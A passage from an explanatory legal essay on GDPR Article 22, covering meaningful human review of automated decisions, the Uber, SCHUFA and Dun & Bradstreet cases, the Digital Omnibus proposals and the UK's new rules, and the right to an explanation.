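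Each part of the test excludes a different kind of token human review. An employee who needs a manager's signature to depart from the software's result lacks authority. A manager who can overrule the software but does not know what its score measures lacks competence. An expert who can overrule it but sees only a name and a score cannot consider all the relevant data. Under the guidelines, controllers should also record how far people take part in the decision, and at what stage, in their data protection impact assessment, the written risk analysis that the GDPR requires for high-risk uses of personal data.

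The word "routinely" is difficult to apply. An employee who agrees with the software 99 times in 100 may be accepting its results without checking them, or she may have read every file and found the software right. The test under the guidelines is her influence on the result, which is much harder to observe than how often she agrees. The SCHUFA ruling gave no guidance on this.

### What the Dutch authority looks for

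The Dutch supervisory authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), has gone into much more detail. In March 2025 it consulted on a draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025). It published the final version on 23 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025). Both versions cover people, technology and design, process, and governance. Like Recital 71, the AP uses "human intervention" in both senses, but its guidance mainly concerns involvement before the decision. The examples below come from the draft.

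The reviewer should know in outline how the algorithm reaches its results, which factors it uses and how often it is wrong. She should also be able to make the decision without it. If nobody has both the professional and the technical knowledge, the AP suggests using a team. It also recognises that an impression is hard to defend against a numerical score. For example, if software scores a job applicant 9 for leadership based on a cover letter, an interviewer who sees little leadership ability in him may be right, but the score looks better founded. One remedy is to have reviewers decide some cases before they see the algorithm's output, then compare their decisions with it.

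A reviewer adds most when she has information that the software lacks. Software may flag a very high amount as a sign of fraud when someone has only misplaced a comma, misinterpret an empty address field when the person has a protected address, or mark a warehouse worker as an underperformer because he clocked in late after seeing the dentist. To catch such errors, the reviewer must be able to look beyond the software's data and sometimes to contact the person. The AP thinks the decision may still count as solely automated if she has no room to do so. But it does not want reviewers to collect everything they can. Unnecessary questions are a burden, and nobody can take in the thousands of data points that some algorithms use.

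The way the screen presents a case can also influence the decision. A red risk score suggests fraud before the reviewer has read anything, and a bare score of 0.5 means little unless she knows what it is based on and how other people score. If she sees the label "potential fraudster" first, she will read the rest of the file in that light. Some interfaces offer only yes or no, where an official might once have found a solution in between. The AP suggests including randomly chosen people whom the software did not select, so that reviewers cannot assume everyone they review is a risk.

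The AP sets no minimum time per case because a suitable time depends on the decision. But it considers human involvement less meaningful the less time a reviewer has, and it is wary of daily targets. As a bad example, it cites research on badly paid content moderators at a large social network, who typically had a few seconds for each post.

An organisation can undermine human review by not telling staff how to correct the system, or by discouraging them from doing so. In one of the AP's examples, a manager receives an automatic warning about an underperforming employee and sees at once that it concerns the wrong person, but nobody has ever told him how to correct the system. In a real case, the handbook of Poland's public employment service told staff that the system recorded every change they made, and a trainer warned them not to correct jobseekers' profiles because the ministry would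 check and they would "have to explain themselves". Staff had the authority to depart from the algorithm but rarely corrected anything. A controller needs to record overrides to know whether its reviewers are doing anything, but the recording may itself discourage them from overriding.

*Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025), the AP's summary of the consultation responses, records that some respondents worried reviewers would end up responsible for the whole process. The AP had already written in the draft that controllers must not shift that responsibility onto reviewers.

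The guidance is a set of questions with no passing score. Controllers would find it hard to use as a defence, but a fixed threshold would be easy to game. If two minutes per case were enough, for example, a company could comply by timing its reviewers, whether or not they properly considered each case.

### The dismissed Uber drivers

The best-known dispute about token involvement concerns drivers whom Uber accused of fraud. Uber messaged them that it had deactivated their accounts, and they lost a significant part of their income. Nobody at Uber had spoken to them, according to WageIndicator's summary of the appeal ruling (*April 2023*).

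Uber argued that people had made the decisions to dismiss the drivers. Its software looked for signs of fraud, and two employees of a risk team then examined each case under internal protocols, according to *Uber judgment* by the law firm BDK Advokati. The Amsterdam District Court accepted this in March 2021 and held that the dismissals were not solely automated. The drivers could not easily contradict Uber because they had no way of seeing what the employees did.

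The same court reached the opposite result in a separate case that became public the next month. It found that Uber had dismissed drivers by automated means and ordered the company to restore their accounts within a week, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021). The order offers little guidance on human involvement because Uber had not appeared to defend itself, so the court had no description of the work of Uber's staff to consider.

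On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned the March ruling for some of the drivers. It found that the human involvement in their dismissals was not "much more than a purely symbolic act", as quoted in the AI Incident Database. The Uber employees worked from an office in Krakow, the drivers had no chance to give their side, and Uber had not made the employees' qualifications clear.

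The drivers' union ADCU later described the review as "nothing more than" symbolic in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties*. The judges' own phrase is slightly milder. They did not have to find that the employees had done nothing, because a small human contribution was still too little to take the dismissals outside Article 22.

The two courts seem to have differed mainly in what they wanted Uber to show. The District Court accepted a description of the procedure. The Court of Appeal wanted to know whether the people in that procedure could have reached a different result for these drivers, and its reasons fit the Working Party test fairly closely. Uber had not shown that its employees were competent, and they did not have the driver's own explanation. Talking to the person will not always be necessary, but an accusation of fraud often depends on why someone did something, such as taking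 a long detour, and trip data may not show that.

Having two employees examine each case did not take Uber's decisions outside Article 22 either. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises the EU's own institutions, similarly advises in *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) that more than one person should independently check decisions with legal effects. But two people who apply the same protocol to the same fraud signals may well make the same mistake.

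In a newer collective claim, the foundation WIE International alleges that Uber sets drivers' pay and allocates rides with no human involvement. The claim therefore does not depend on showing that human review was only token.

### Jobseekers and tax returns

Public bodies often say that an official makes the final decision, as Austria's public employment service did about its jobseeker forecasts. In 2020, the Austrian data protection authority (Datenschutzbehörde) ordered the service to stop using the system, but a lower court lifted the order because advisers made the final decision and had been instructed and trained in how to use the forecast.

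In December 2023 the Verwaltungsgerichtshof annulled that ruling because it considered the advisers' formal final say insufficient. It left open whether the forecast decisively guided the advisers, and so whether they or the software made the decisions. The AP cites the case for the narrower point that a controller must train and instruct its reviewers not to adopt the algorithm's results uncritically. However, a controller's course materials cannot prove that its advisers think for themselves.

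The Dutch Tax Administration, which uses software to pick out tax returns that need extra attention, shows how hard it can be for a large organisation to tell whether human involvement takes its own decisions outside Article 22. In October 2024 the Dutch data protection authority (AP) advised the government, in *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten*, on when such selection needs a specific law. Without one, the selection may significantly affect people only after meaningful human involvement, such as a proper manual check of the return.

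The AP then asked the Tax Administration what it was doing in practice, and set out the answers in *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken* (August 2025). The Tax Administration had more than 100 selection tools in use. It reported a human step for over three quarters of them and none for almost 15%, and did not know for a few. The AP told it to find out whether the reported steps were meaningful. Fewer than 10% of the tools belonged to a process with a completed data protection impact assessment, where controllers should record human involvement under the Working Party guidelines.

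A tool needs no human step if being selected has no serious effect, and the AP thinks that a light, ordinary check normally has none, so these figures do not show that 15% of the tools broke the law. Nor does the three-quarters figure show that human involvement was meaningful, because it counts steps that the organisation itself described as human. In its reply, the Belastingdienst (the Tax Administration's Dutch name) listed among the AP's serious concerns that it sometimes lacked meaningful involvement or could not yet demonstrate it.

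The AP also clarified that human review after the decision does not make a prohibited automated decision lawful. The reviewer has to assess the software's selection before it has any consequences, and her assessment, rather than the computer's, has to determine what those consequences are. If she lacks relevant data, has too little time or cannot understand the system, the decision may still count as solely automated.

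### 400 cases a day

Two common figures, how many cases a reviewer clears and how often she departs from the software, are weak evidence of whether her involvement takes a decision outside Article 22. In an invented example, software at a consumer lender recommends accepting or refusing each loan application, and an analyst clears the recommendations. She clears 400 in an eight-hour day and departs from the software in 3 of 2,000 cases over a five-day week.

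If she handles 400 files in eight hours, she spends an average of 72 seconds on each, or less if she takes a lunch break. If it takes five minutes to read a file properly, 400 files would take more than 33 hours, so she cannot have read them all properly. But she may still have read some with care. She could spend 10 seconds on each of 300 plain acceptances and have over four minutes for each of the other 100. If those 100 are the refusals, she gave real attention to the applicants with the most reason to complain.

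She departed from 3 of the software's 2,000 recommendations, an override rate of 0.15%, but that rate doesn't measure how well she reviewed them. She would be an excellent reviewer if 4 recommendations were wrong and she corrected 3 of them, but the rate would be the same if 100 were wrong and she missed 97. The rate also doesn't show whether her three changes were improvements.

Accuracy is only indirect evidence of whether a person took part in the decision, which is the test under Article 22. The lender's decisions are solely automated if the analyst never looks at the files, even if the software makes no mistakes. If she weighs every file and agrees with the software 2,000 times, there is a good case that she took part in all 2,000 decisions. The software's error rate matters because a reviewer who examines the files should catch a fair share of the errors.

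A low override rate may count against the reviewer, but the lender cannot solve the problem by getting her to disagree more often, because a high rate may count against the system. The EDPS warns that a system that needs frequent human correction to work properly has a design fault and should not be in use until it is fixed.

Better records would settle most of this. The EDPS wrote its checklist as a self-assessment aid rather than a test of compliance, but much of the following list comes from it or from the AP's draft:

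- the time the analyst spent on each file, with acceptances and refusals separated, and any daily quota
- every override, with her reason for it
- what the screen showed her, and whether she opened anything beyond the recommendation
- a sample of decisions, both favourable and unfavourable, that someone else has checked
- her decisions on files where she could not see the software's recommendation
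- her speed and accuracy on files with planted errors
- complaints and objections from applicants, and their outcomes

Planted errors would probably be the best evidence of whether the reviewer or the software is deciding. If the lender plants 20 errors and she finds 18, her low override rate probably reflects accurate software. If she finds only 2, the software is deciding. A bad result is stronger evidence than a good one, though, because planted errors may be more obvious than real ones and she may have learned to expect them.

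A 10% sample, which the EDPS mentions as a possibility, would cover 200 of the week's 2,000 files. Even if a second analyst found no wrong recommendations among them, the true error rate could be as high as about 1.5% at the usual 95% confidence level. That would be 30 wrong recommendations in a week when the first analyst changed three. The lender would need a much larger sample, collected over months, to show that she had so few to correct.

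### Proving that nobody looked

A refused applicant has none of these records. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) consider it almost impossible for outsiders to prove that a human actually made a decision. They explain that automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output, is hard to prove afterwards because a court usually sees only one decision, while a habit of deferring shows only over many. Re-creating the review as an experiment would usually cost too much. They expect courts to depend on experts who examine the working conditions, including time stamps that may reveal a lack of attention.

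The controller holds those time stamps, so the result may depend on who bears the burden of proof. The GDPR requires controllers to demonstrate that they comply with its basic principles. If courts apply the same approach to human involvement, gaps in the records will count against the company, much as Uber's silence about its employees' qualifications did in 2023. The person may still have to give the court some reason for doubt. The Austrian energy customer could do so because he received a welcome and a rejection within the same minute, but a customer would not have that evidence if the company held its automated refusals until the next morning.

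Disclosure could help by giving the person something specific to dispute. Veale, Binns and Van Kleek (2018), in *Some HCI Priorities for GDPR-Compliant Machine Learning*, point to French rules under which public bodies must in some cases tell people how, and how much, an algorithm contributed to an administrative decision. But the disclosure still comes from the organisation that made the decision, and if that organisation honestly overestimates its own reviewers, the disclosure will contain the same error.

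Supervisory authorities are better placed because they can demand logs and question staff. The tax case shows that this takes time even when the controller cooperates. The AP asked its questions in March 2025, and the next step, a request for a plan, came five months later.

### Software that outperforms its reviewer

Veale and colleagues argue that, under the Working Party test, a system that people expect to outperform humans must always count as solely automated. Reviewers who often overrule such a system are at best arbitrary and may do harm, but if they never overrule it, they have no influence on the result. Training and time will not solve this problem for controllers that use these systems.

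This is right if the reviewer has the same information as the software and cannot tell which outputs are wrong. But software can be more accurate on average and still make mistakes that a person would recognise. Suppose it decides 98 of 100 benefit claims correctly, while an official working alone would get 90 right. If both of the software's mistakes come from empty address fields, an official who corrects only those can bring the total to 100, even though she is less accurate overall. Her review can matter even if she does not routinely disagree with the software, as long as she checks each claim for problems it cannot detect.

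As controllers give their software more information, reviewers have less to do. It also becomes harder to answer yes when the AP asks whether they could make the decision without the algorithm. At some point the honest course is to accept that the software decides and to look for an exception in Article 22(2). A controller may be reluctant to do this, because Article 22 protects a person's part in the decision however accurate the software is. A very accurate system with no useful role for a reviewer therefore needs an exception, while a less accurate system with a reviewer who has real work to do can operate without one.

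### Oversight under the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Article 26 requires the organisations that use those systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The law firm DLA Piper sees the AI Act and data protection law as increasingly converging on the same practical expectations.

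Laux and Ruschemeier argue that complying with the AI Act does not take a controller's decisions outside Article 22. As they read SCHUFA, the Court of Justice looked at the whole process and asked whether the final decision rested decisively on an earlier automated one, even if the person responsible had real power to decide otherwise. The AI Act's duties concern how companies design systems and staff their oversight. A bank could fulfil all of them, and warn its analysts about automation bias, while the analysts keep following the credit score.

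Their conclusion is sound even without SCHUFA. The AI Act calls for overseers who can interrupt a system when something goes wrong. One employee could do that for thousands of loan decisions an hour by watching a dashboard for unusual patterns and stopping the software if she sees one. However well she does this, she has not considered any particular applicant's case, so each refusal is still solely automated.

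The argument from SCHUFA is harder to apply to a bank whose analysts read the files. If only the weight of the score matters, Article 22 could cover decisions by an analyst who studies each application and nearly always reaches the same answer as the software, as well as decisions by one who never looks. The Working Party test would treat the two differently, because only the first analyst considers all the relevant data. SCHUFA does not settle which test applies, because the case concerned only the agency's score.

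## When fully automated decisions are permitted

A controller that lets software make serious decisions about people without human involvement needs one of the three exceptions in Article 22(2) for each kind of decision. For example, an exception that covers a bank's automated loan refusals may not cover its automated account closures.

### Decisions that a contract needs

The first exception covers decisions that are necessary for entering into or performing a contract. The Working Party guidelines give the example of an employer that advertises a popular job and receives tens of thousands of applications. Spending three minutes on each of 20,000 applications would take 1,000 hours, or about 25 weeks of full-time work for one person. By then the best candidates will have found other jobs, so the employer may let software reject the irrelevant applications. An employer with 200 applications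 could read them all in ten hours, so it can hardly argue that it needs software to reject anyone.

Controllers often show only that the contract requires a decision. A lender has to decide whether to lend, but it must also show why software has to make that decision alone. A clause in the lender's terms saying that software will assess every application does not show this, because a company could then make any automated decision necessary by writing it into its terms.

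A credit agency whose score counts as a decision under SCHUFA usually has no contract with the borrower. It could try to rely on the borrower's contract with the bank, because Article 22 refers to a contract with "a" controller rather than "the" controller. The agency would have to show that the bank could not make the loan without that particular automated score, which is difficult if the bank also has payslips and a payment history. In the KSV1870 case, the Austrian authority found that an exception applied to the energy supplier but not to the agency.

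### How necessary is "necessary"?

On a strict reading, a contract justifies an automated decision only if the controller has no other workable way to make the decision. On a looser reading, it is enough that the decision really serves the contract, even if an employee could have made it.

The Working Party's guidelines took the strict view that automation is not necessary if the controller could achieve the same goal by other effective and less intrusive means. The Court of Justice has also interpreted "necessary" strictly in Article 6, where it permits the use of data that a contract requires. In a July 2023 ruling on Meta's use of personal data for advertising, the Court held that the processing must be objectively indispensable to the contract, with no workable, less intrusive alternative. It is not enough for the processing to be useful, or for the contract to mention it.

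The best argument for the looser reading is that the strict one could leave the exception almost empty, because with enough staff and time, people can make nearly any decision that software makes. A human decision is still the less intrusive option under Article 22, whose drafters were mainly worried about people losing any say in decisions about them. Some applicants may find human review more intrusive because they would rather have a program go through their bank statements than a stranger, but that objection is about who sees their data.

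The strict reading also does not require a company to replace all its software with people. Suppose an online bank receives 1,200 loan applications a day and an analyst needs 20 minutes to decide each one. The bank would need 50 analysts on eight-hour shifts, which it could reasonably call unworkable. But if software approved three quarters of the applications and analysts decided the other 300, the bank would need only 13 analysts. Unlike the looser reading, the strict reading would require the bank to explain why it cannot work this way, and an explanation based only on cost might not be enough.

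### Decisions that a law authorises

The second exception applies only if an EU or national law authorises the decision. Since SCHUFA, that law must itself provide at least the three safeguards named in Article 22(3).

German tax assessments are a fairly good fit. Germany's Fiscal Code lets tax offices assess a return by software alone unless there is a reason for an official to deal with it. Taxpayers can create such a reason by writing an explanation in a field provided for it, and they can object to the assessment afterwards.

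The Dutch law that supplements the GDPR has a more general authorisation, which permits automated decisions that are necessary for a legal obligation or a task in the public interest but excludes decisions based on profiling. An agency can therefore let software calculate child benefit from the number and ages of someone's children. If a risk model classifies the parent as a likely fraudster, the agency cannot use the same provision to stop the benefit on that basis. It would need a more specific law, or an official who really makes the decision.

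A legal duty to make a decision is not permission to automate it. For example, EU law requires lenders to assess whether consumers can repay, but that duty does not establish whether software may make the assessment alone.

### Germany's scoring provision

SCHUFA's best chance of qualifying for an exception was section 31 of the German Federal Data Protection Act, which lets companies use a score that predicts someone's behaviour when they decide on a contract with that person. The score must use a scientifically recognised statistical method and cannot be based on address data alone.

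The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that section 31 was compatible with EU law, partly because the provision governs the use of scores, while the dispute was about producing them. The Court of Justice reported these doubts and explained that if section 31 was invalid and no other exception applied, SCHUFA was acting without a legal basis and automatically breaching the prohibition.

The Court of Justice left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether section 31 was compatible with the GDPR, including whether it met the requirements of Articles 5 and 6. Those requirements are hard for a scoring law to meet. Credit agencies usually rely on their legitimate interests as the ground for using data, which requires them to weigh those interests against the person's, and a member state cannot fix the result in advance for every case.

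The German government responded quickly. In February 2024 it approved a bill that would have replaced section 31 with a new section 37a, covering both the making and the use of scores. The bill excluded several kinds of data from scoring altogether:

- special category data
- names, and data from people's use of social networks
- payments into and out of bank accounts
- addresses

The bill would also have prohibited scoring children. It lapsed when the Bundestag's term ended early and Germany elected a new parliament in February 2025, so section 31 stayed in place and the doubts about it remained unresolved. A credit agency's safest defence was then to argue that its clients did not draw strongly on its scores. That argument succeeded before the Munich court that summer.

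### Decisions that the person agrees to

Consent under the GDPR must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and the person can withdraw it at any time. *Explicit* consent also needs an express statement, such as a ticked box beside a sentence describing what the person is agreeing to.

A lender could meet this test by letting applicants choose between a decision by software in a minute and a decision by an analyst within two days, for the same loan on the same terms. An applicant who chooses the software after a plain explanation of how it works has made a real choice.

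An employer that makes every candidate take a video interview scored by software has a much weaker case for relying on consent, even if every candidate ticks the box. Anyone who refuses is no longer considered for the job, and people who need a job are in a poor position to bargain. The same applies to a public body that asks benefit claimants to consent.

Companies also mistake other kinds of agreement for explicit consent. A customer who accepts the general terms or agrees to a credit check has not explicitly consented to a decision made without human involvement.

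Offering a human alternative makes consent freer, but on the strict reading it also suggests that automation is not necessary for the contract. A lender that offers both automated and human decisions should therefore rely on the consent exception. A lender that cannot offer human decisions has to argue that automation is necessary for the contract, because its customers have no real choice.

### When the data are sensitive

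A fully automated decision that uses special category data must fall under an exception and also satisfy Article 22(4), which requires either explicit consent to the use of the data or a law that serves a substantial public interest. The GDPR's other grounds for using such data, such as those for medical care or employment law, do not permit automated decisions.

A travel insurer that wants software to accept or reject people based on a health questionnaire therefore cannot rely on the contract alone. It could ask for explicit consent to use the health data and let those who refuse speak to an underwriter. If the only alternative is no insurance, it is doubtful that the consent is valid.

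German law, for example, authorises insurers to let software decide claims, including those involving health data, if they grant the request or apply a binding scale of fees for medical treatment. If an insurer applies such a scale and does not pay the claim in full, it must offer human intervention and let the customer contest the decision. The authorisation is narrow and mostly covers decisions that few customers would want to contest.

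Controllers tend to miss sensitive data that isn't labelled as such. In August 2022, in a Lithuanian case about officials' declarations of interests, the Court of Justice held that data that indirectly reveal something sensitive count as special category data, such as a partner's name that reveals sexual orientation. In October 2024, it treated orders for medicines from an online pharmacy as health data. A lender's software that reads three months of bank transactions may find union subscriptions, pharmacy bills and donations to a mosque.

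If the software uses those entries to predict repayment, the stricter rule should apply. Whether it applies is less clear if the software only adds up monthly spending, because the decision then rests on the total rather than on what any payment reveals. The lender would be wise to filter out such entries before scoring anyone, although the filter has to process a union subscription to recognise it.

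### The Commission's permission list

The Digital Omnibus would settle the dispute over "necessary" in favour of companies. The Commission's November 2025 text replaces the first two paragraphs of Article 22 with a single one, which drops the right not to be subject to a decision. Under the new paragraph, a decision with legal or similarly significant effects "may be based solely on automated processing" only where one of the same three exceptions applies. The text also adds to the contract exception that a decision can be necessary "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) reproduces this addition in a draft that runs the old and new wording together.

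The Commission gave legal certainty as its reason. It explained in the accompanying recital that a controller may use software even if a human could also make the decision. If several automated methods work equally well, the controller should choose the least intrusive one. The bank with 1,200 applications would then compare only automated methods, and would no longer have to consider whether its 13 analysts could make the decisions.

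More broadly, the Commission wanted to stimulate innovation and cut compliance costs while keeping the same level of data protection. The European Parliament's official summary of the proposal, *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*, mentions an ambition to "radically lighten the regulatory load".

EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, objected that the proposal turns a prohibition into a permission and loosens the necessity test. It warned that automated decisions could become the default in employment, credit and access to services, and that human intervention might become a formality.

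The second objection, about necessity, is stronger than the first, about losing the word "right". Since SCHUFA, Article 22 has prohibited automated decisions outside the exceptions, and the Commission's text does the same by permitting them "only where" an exception applies. Losing the word "right" could still matter, because courts usually interpret exceptions to a right narrowly and may be less inclined to do so with a list of permissions. But the new wording on necessity would change the result directly. Almost any company that sells on credit, insures people or hires them is deciding whether to enter a contract, and under the Commission's text it would not have to explain why it doesn't have a person make that decision.

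The privacy group noyb has objected to both the proposal's content and the way the Commission made it. In *AI* (2026), noyb criticised the Commission for using a fast-track procedure without assessing the effects on fundamental rights. It mainly criticised a separate clause, which it believes would make almost any use of personal data "in the context of AI" lawful as a legitimate interest. That clause would not itself permit automated decisions, because legitimate interest is not one of the exceptions in Article 22. But if noyb is right about how far the clause reaches, Article 22 would become one of the few remaining limits on what companies do with AI and personal data, and a loose test of necessity would harm people more.

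The EDPB and the EDPS issued their joint opinion on the Omnibus on 10 February 2026. According to White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, they opposed the proposed change to the definition of personal data. Wojciech Wiewiórowski, who heads the EDPS, insisted that changes to the GDPR must "actually clarify obligations" while keeping a high level of protection. By that standard, the new Article 22 does well on clarity. Whether it keeps the level of protection depends on how one interpreted "necessary" before the change.

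### What the member states and Parliament want

The Omnibus can become law only if the Council and the Parliament agree on a text. The Council's first draft of early 2026 seemed to leave Article 22 unchanged. EDRi welcomed this in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), along with the removal of several other changes to the GDPR.

The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus): Explanatory note accompanying the Presidency compromise text* (2026) describes an April compromise between the current Article 22 and the Commission's version. At the request of several governments, the Presidency, the member state that chairs the talks, restored the right not to be subject to an automated decision and kept the structure of a prohibition with limited exceptions. All three exceptions stayed as they are in the GDPR. The substance of the Commission's addition on necessity moved from the article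 to recital 38, under which a contract can make an automated decision necessary even if the decision could be reached without automation. The Presidency had considered the joint opinion of the EDPB and the EDPS in preparing the April text, but for Article 22 it cited only the wishes of governments.

The draft of 21 May has the same structure. Its three paragraphs cover the right and its exceptions, then the safeguards, then the rule on special category data. Its recital seems to keep the Commission's point that a controller may use software even when a human could make the decision.

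Moving the point to a recital weakens it, but perhaps not by much, since the Court of Justice drew on Recital 71 in SCHUFA. A bank could cite Recital 38 against anyone who argued that its analysts should have made the decision. The person could answer that the article still contains the word "necessary", that the Court of Justice has interpreted that word strictly elsewhere, and that a recital cannot override an article. The bank would probably win more often than it does now, but its position would be less certain than under the Commission's text.

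Under the May draft, the Omnibus would also add a new ground for using special category data that remain by accident in an AI system. But automated decisions based on special category data would still require explicit consent or substantial public interest. A company could therefore keep the remaining data in its model under the new ground, but that ground would not permit it to base automated decisions on them.

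On 21 October 2026 the governments agreed on their negotiating mandate, document ST 14756/26. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. White's summary covers personal data, AI training, cookies and security incident reporting, but does not mention Article 22. This omission suggests automated decisions were not among the last disputed points. However, a news summary is poor evidence of exact wording, so the April note remains the clearer guide to what the governments intended.

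Some businesses think the Council has been too cautious about the GDPR in general. *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, from the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, calls the Council's approach a step in completely the wrong direction.

The Parliament has no position yet. On 25 June, its civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report that largely preserves the GDPR's safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Members then proposed many changes, and noyb's *Ranking* (2026) analyses more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and the rules for electronic privacy. In early October, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) described the camps in Parliament as still far apart. Rudl expects a position in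 February 2027, and the final negotiations cannot begin before then. Until the two institutions agree, the current Article 22 applies unchanged.

### The United Kingdom's version

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR as domestic law when it left the EU, and has since gone further than the Commission proposes. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 received royal assent on 19 June 2025. It replaces Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026.

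Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, and significant if it has a legal or similarly significant effect. Anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. These UK provisions are roughly what the Working Party had recommended, but they are legally binding.

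Under Article 22B, a controller may take fully automated decisions without a special exception unless they rest, even partly, on special category data. Decisions that use such data are allowed if the person gives explicit consent covering all the personal data behind the decision. Without that consent, the decision must be necessary for a contract, or required or authorised by law, and the use of the special category data must be necessary for reasons of substantial public interest.

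Article 22B also bars a controller from leaving a significant decision to software alone if it relies on a "recognised" legitimate interest to process the data. The Act created a list of these interests, such as detecting crime and protecting vulnerable people, which a controller does not have to weigh against the person's interests. The ban makes sense because the person would otherwise lose both that weighing and human involvement in the decision.

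Article 22C requires safeguards for every significant automated decision, including those authorised by law. These safeguards are much like the EU's, but the controller must also give the person information about the decisions taken. Article 22D lets the government make regulations that add safeguards and specify what counts as meaningful human involvement or a similarly significant effect. A minister could use this power to close a loophole quickly, or to declare that fairly limited review is meaningful.

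Much therefore depends on the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office. In June 2025 it committed to updating its guidance on automated decisions and preparing a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decision-making. In its older guidance, it already expected reviewers to have real influence on the outcome and the authority to go against the software's recommendation.

### One refusal under three laws

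Suppose Marta applies for a €4,000 loan from an online bank that receives 1,200 applications a day. The bank's software rejects her application within seconds because of her income, her other debts and two missed payments. The bank has not asked for her consent, and no law authorises it to let software decide.

Under current EU law, the bank has to rely on the contract exception, and on the strict reading it must explain why its analysts could not have decided the 300 applications that the software would refuse that day. If its only reason is the cost of 13 salaries, the refusal may well be unlawful. If it has a better reason, the refusal stands unless Marta contests it successfully. From 20 November 2026, member states must also apply a new consumer credit directive, which gives her, as a consumer, a right to human intervention if the bank's assessment involves automated processing, even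 if an analyst took part.

Under the Commission's proposal, the bank needs to decide whether Marta can repay before it lends to her, and the 13 analysts are irrelevant. She could still object if the bank used more intrusive software than it needed, such as a program that reads all her transactions but predicts repayment no better than one that uses only her income and debts.

If Marta lived in Leeds and applied to a British bank, the bank would not need an exception. It would still need an ordinary legal ground for using her data, and its legitimate interest in avoiding bad loans would probably qualify. It would also have to inform her about the decision and let her challenge it.

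Marta can therefore ask for a human review under all three laws. The laws differ in whether the bank must first justify making the decision without human involvement, which matters most to applicants who accept a refusal and never ask for a review.

If the British bank's software also counted Marta's trade union subscription against her, the bank would need either her explicit consent to the use of all the data behind the decision, or proof both that the decision was necessary for the contract and that a substantial public interest required the use of her union membership. Such an interest is hard to imagine. An EU bank would face much the same obstacle under the current article and under the Commission's proposal, which does not change the rule on special category data.

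## What explanation the person is owed

Article 22 lets people contest an automated decision, but they can't say much against it until they know the reasons for it. When an online bank's software rejected Marta's loan application, she could only reply that she is a reliable borrower. If she knew that two missed payments had counted against her, she could check whether she had really missed them.

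Article 22 contains no duty to give reasons. The GDPR's information duties are in Articles 13, 14 and 15, and scholars disagreed for years about whether these include a right to an explanation. In February 2025 the Court of Justice held that Article 15 gives people this right.

### What controllers must say, and when

Article 13 applies when a controller collects data from the person, and Article 14 when it gets the data from someone else, as credit agencies usually do. Under both, the controller must tell the person, without being asked, that it makes automated decisions covered by Article 22. It must also give "meaningful information about the logic involved" and explain the significance and envisaged consequences for the person. Article 13 requires this information when the data are collected, and Article 14 usually within a month of obtaining them. A bank therefore has to give applicants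 this information when they apply, before it makes a decision.

Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to the same information on request, including after a decision. The controller normally has a month to answer. In the KSV1870 case, the Austrian authority found a breach at both stages. The energy customer had received no information about automated decisions in advance, and no complete answer after he asked in January 2024.

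"Meaningful information about the logic" could mean a general description of the system, its formula, the weight of each factor, or the reasons for one person's result. The Working Party guidelines favoured simple statements of the criteria and did not require disclosure of the full algorithm. *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) reports that, as good practice, the guidelines recommend that a controller name the categories of data it uses and explain why they matter, how it builds a profile, including any statistics, and how the profile leads to the decision. A lender that relies on a credit score must be able to explain the score to the applicant. The guidelines did not settle how closely this information has to be tailored to the individual.

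### The dispute over a right to explanation

In 2017, Wachter and colleagues denied that the GDPR contains such a right, partly because the recital is not binding. They also argued that because Articles 13 and 14 apply before any decision is made, "the logic involved" can only mean how the system works in general. Article 15 uses the same phrase, so it should mean the same thing there. On this reading, Marta could find out how the bank's software treats applicants but not why it rejected her.

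The best reply relies on the right to contest a decision in Article 22(3). State and colleagues write that an explanation appears to be a prerequisite for contesting a decision, because someone who has to guess at the reasons cannot show that they are wrong. The timing argument is also weaker for Article 15, since a person can use it after the decision, when there are reasons to give. France and Hungary wrote a right to an explanation into national law while scholars still disagreed about whether the GDPR contains one.

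The 2017 reading is closer to the GDPR's wording, but the reply better explains why the information duties exist. Wachter and Mittelstadt were open to explanations, and in 2018 they and Chris Russell proposed a kind that tells people what would have had to be different for them to get another result.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act has since created a separate right to an explanation of individual decisions based on the output of high-risk AI systems.

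### A phone contract for €10 a month

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused to conclude or extend a €10-a-month contract with a woman identified as CK. It relied on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, then called Bisnode, which found her insufficiently creditworthy. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (CJEU, 2025) recounts her long attempt to find out why.

CK went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic. The agency appealed to the Federal Administrative Court, arguing that a trade secret excused it from telling her more. It had sent her a score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". On 23 October 2019 the court held that this did not let her understand how the agency had arrived at its forecast, and that the agency should at least have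 explained properly why it could not say more.

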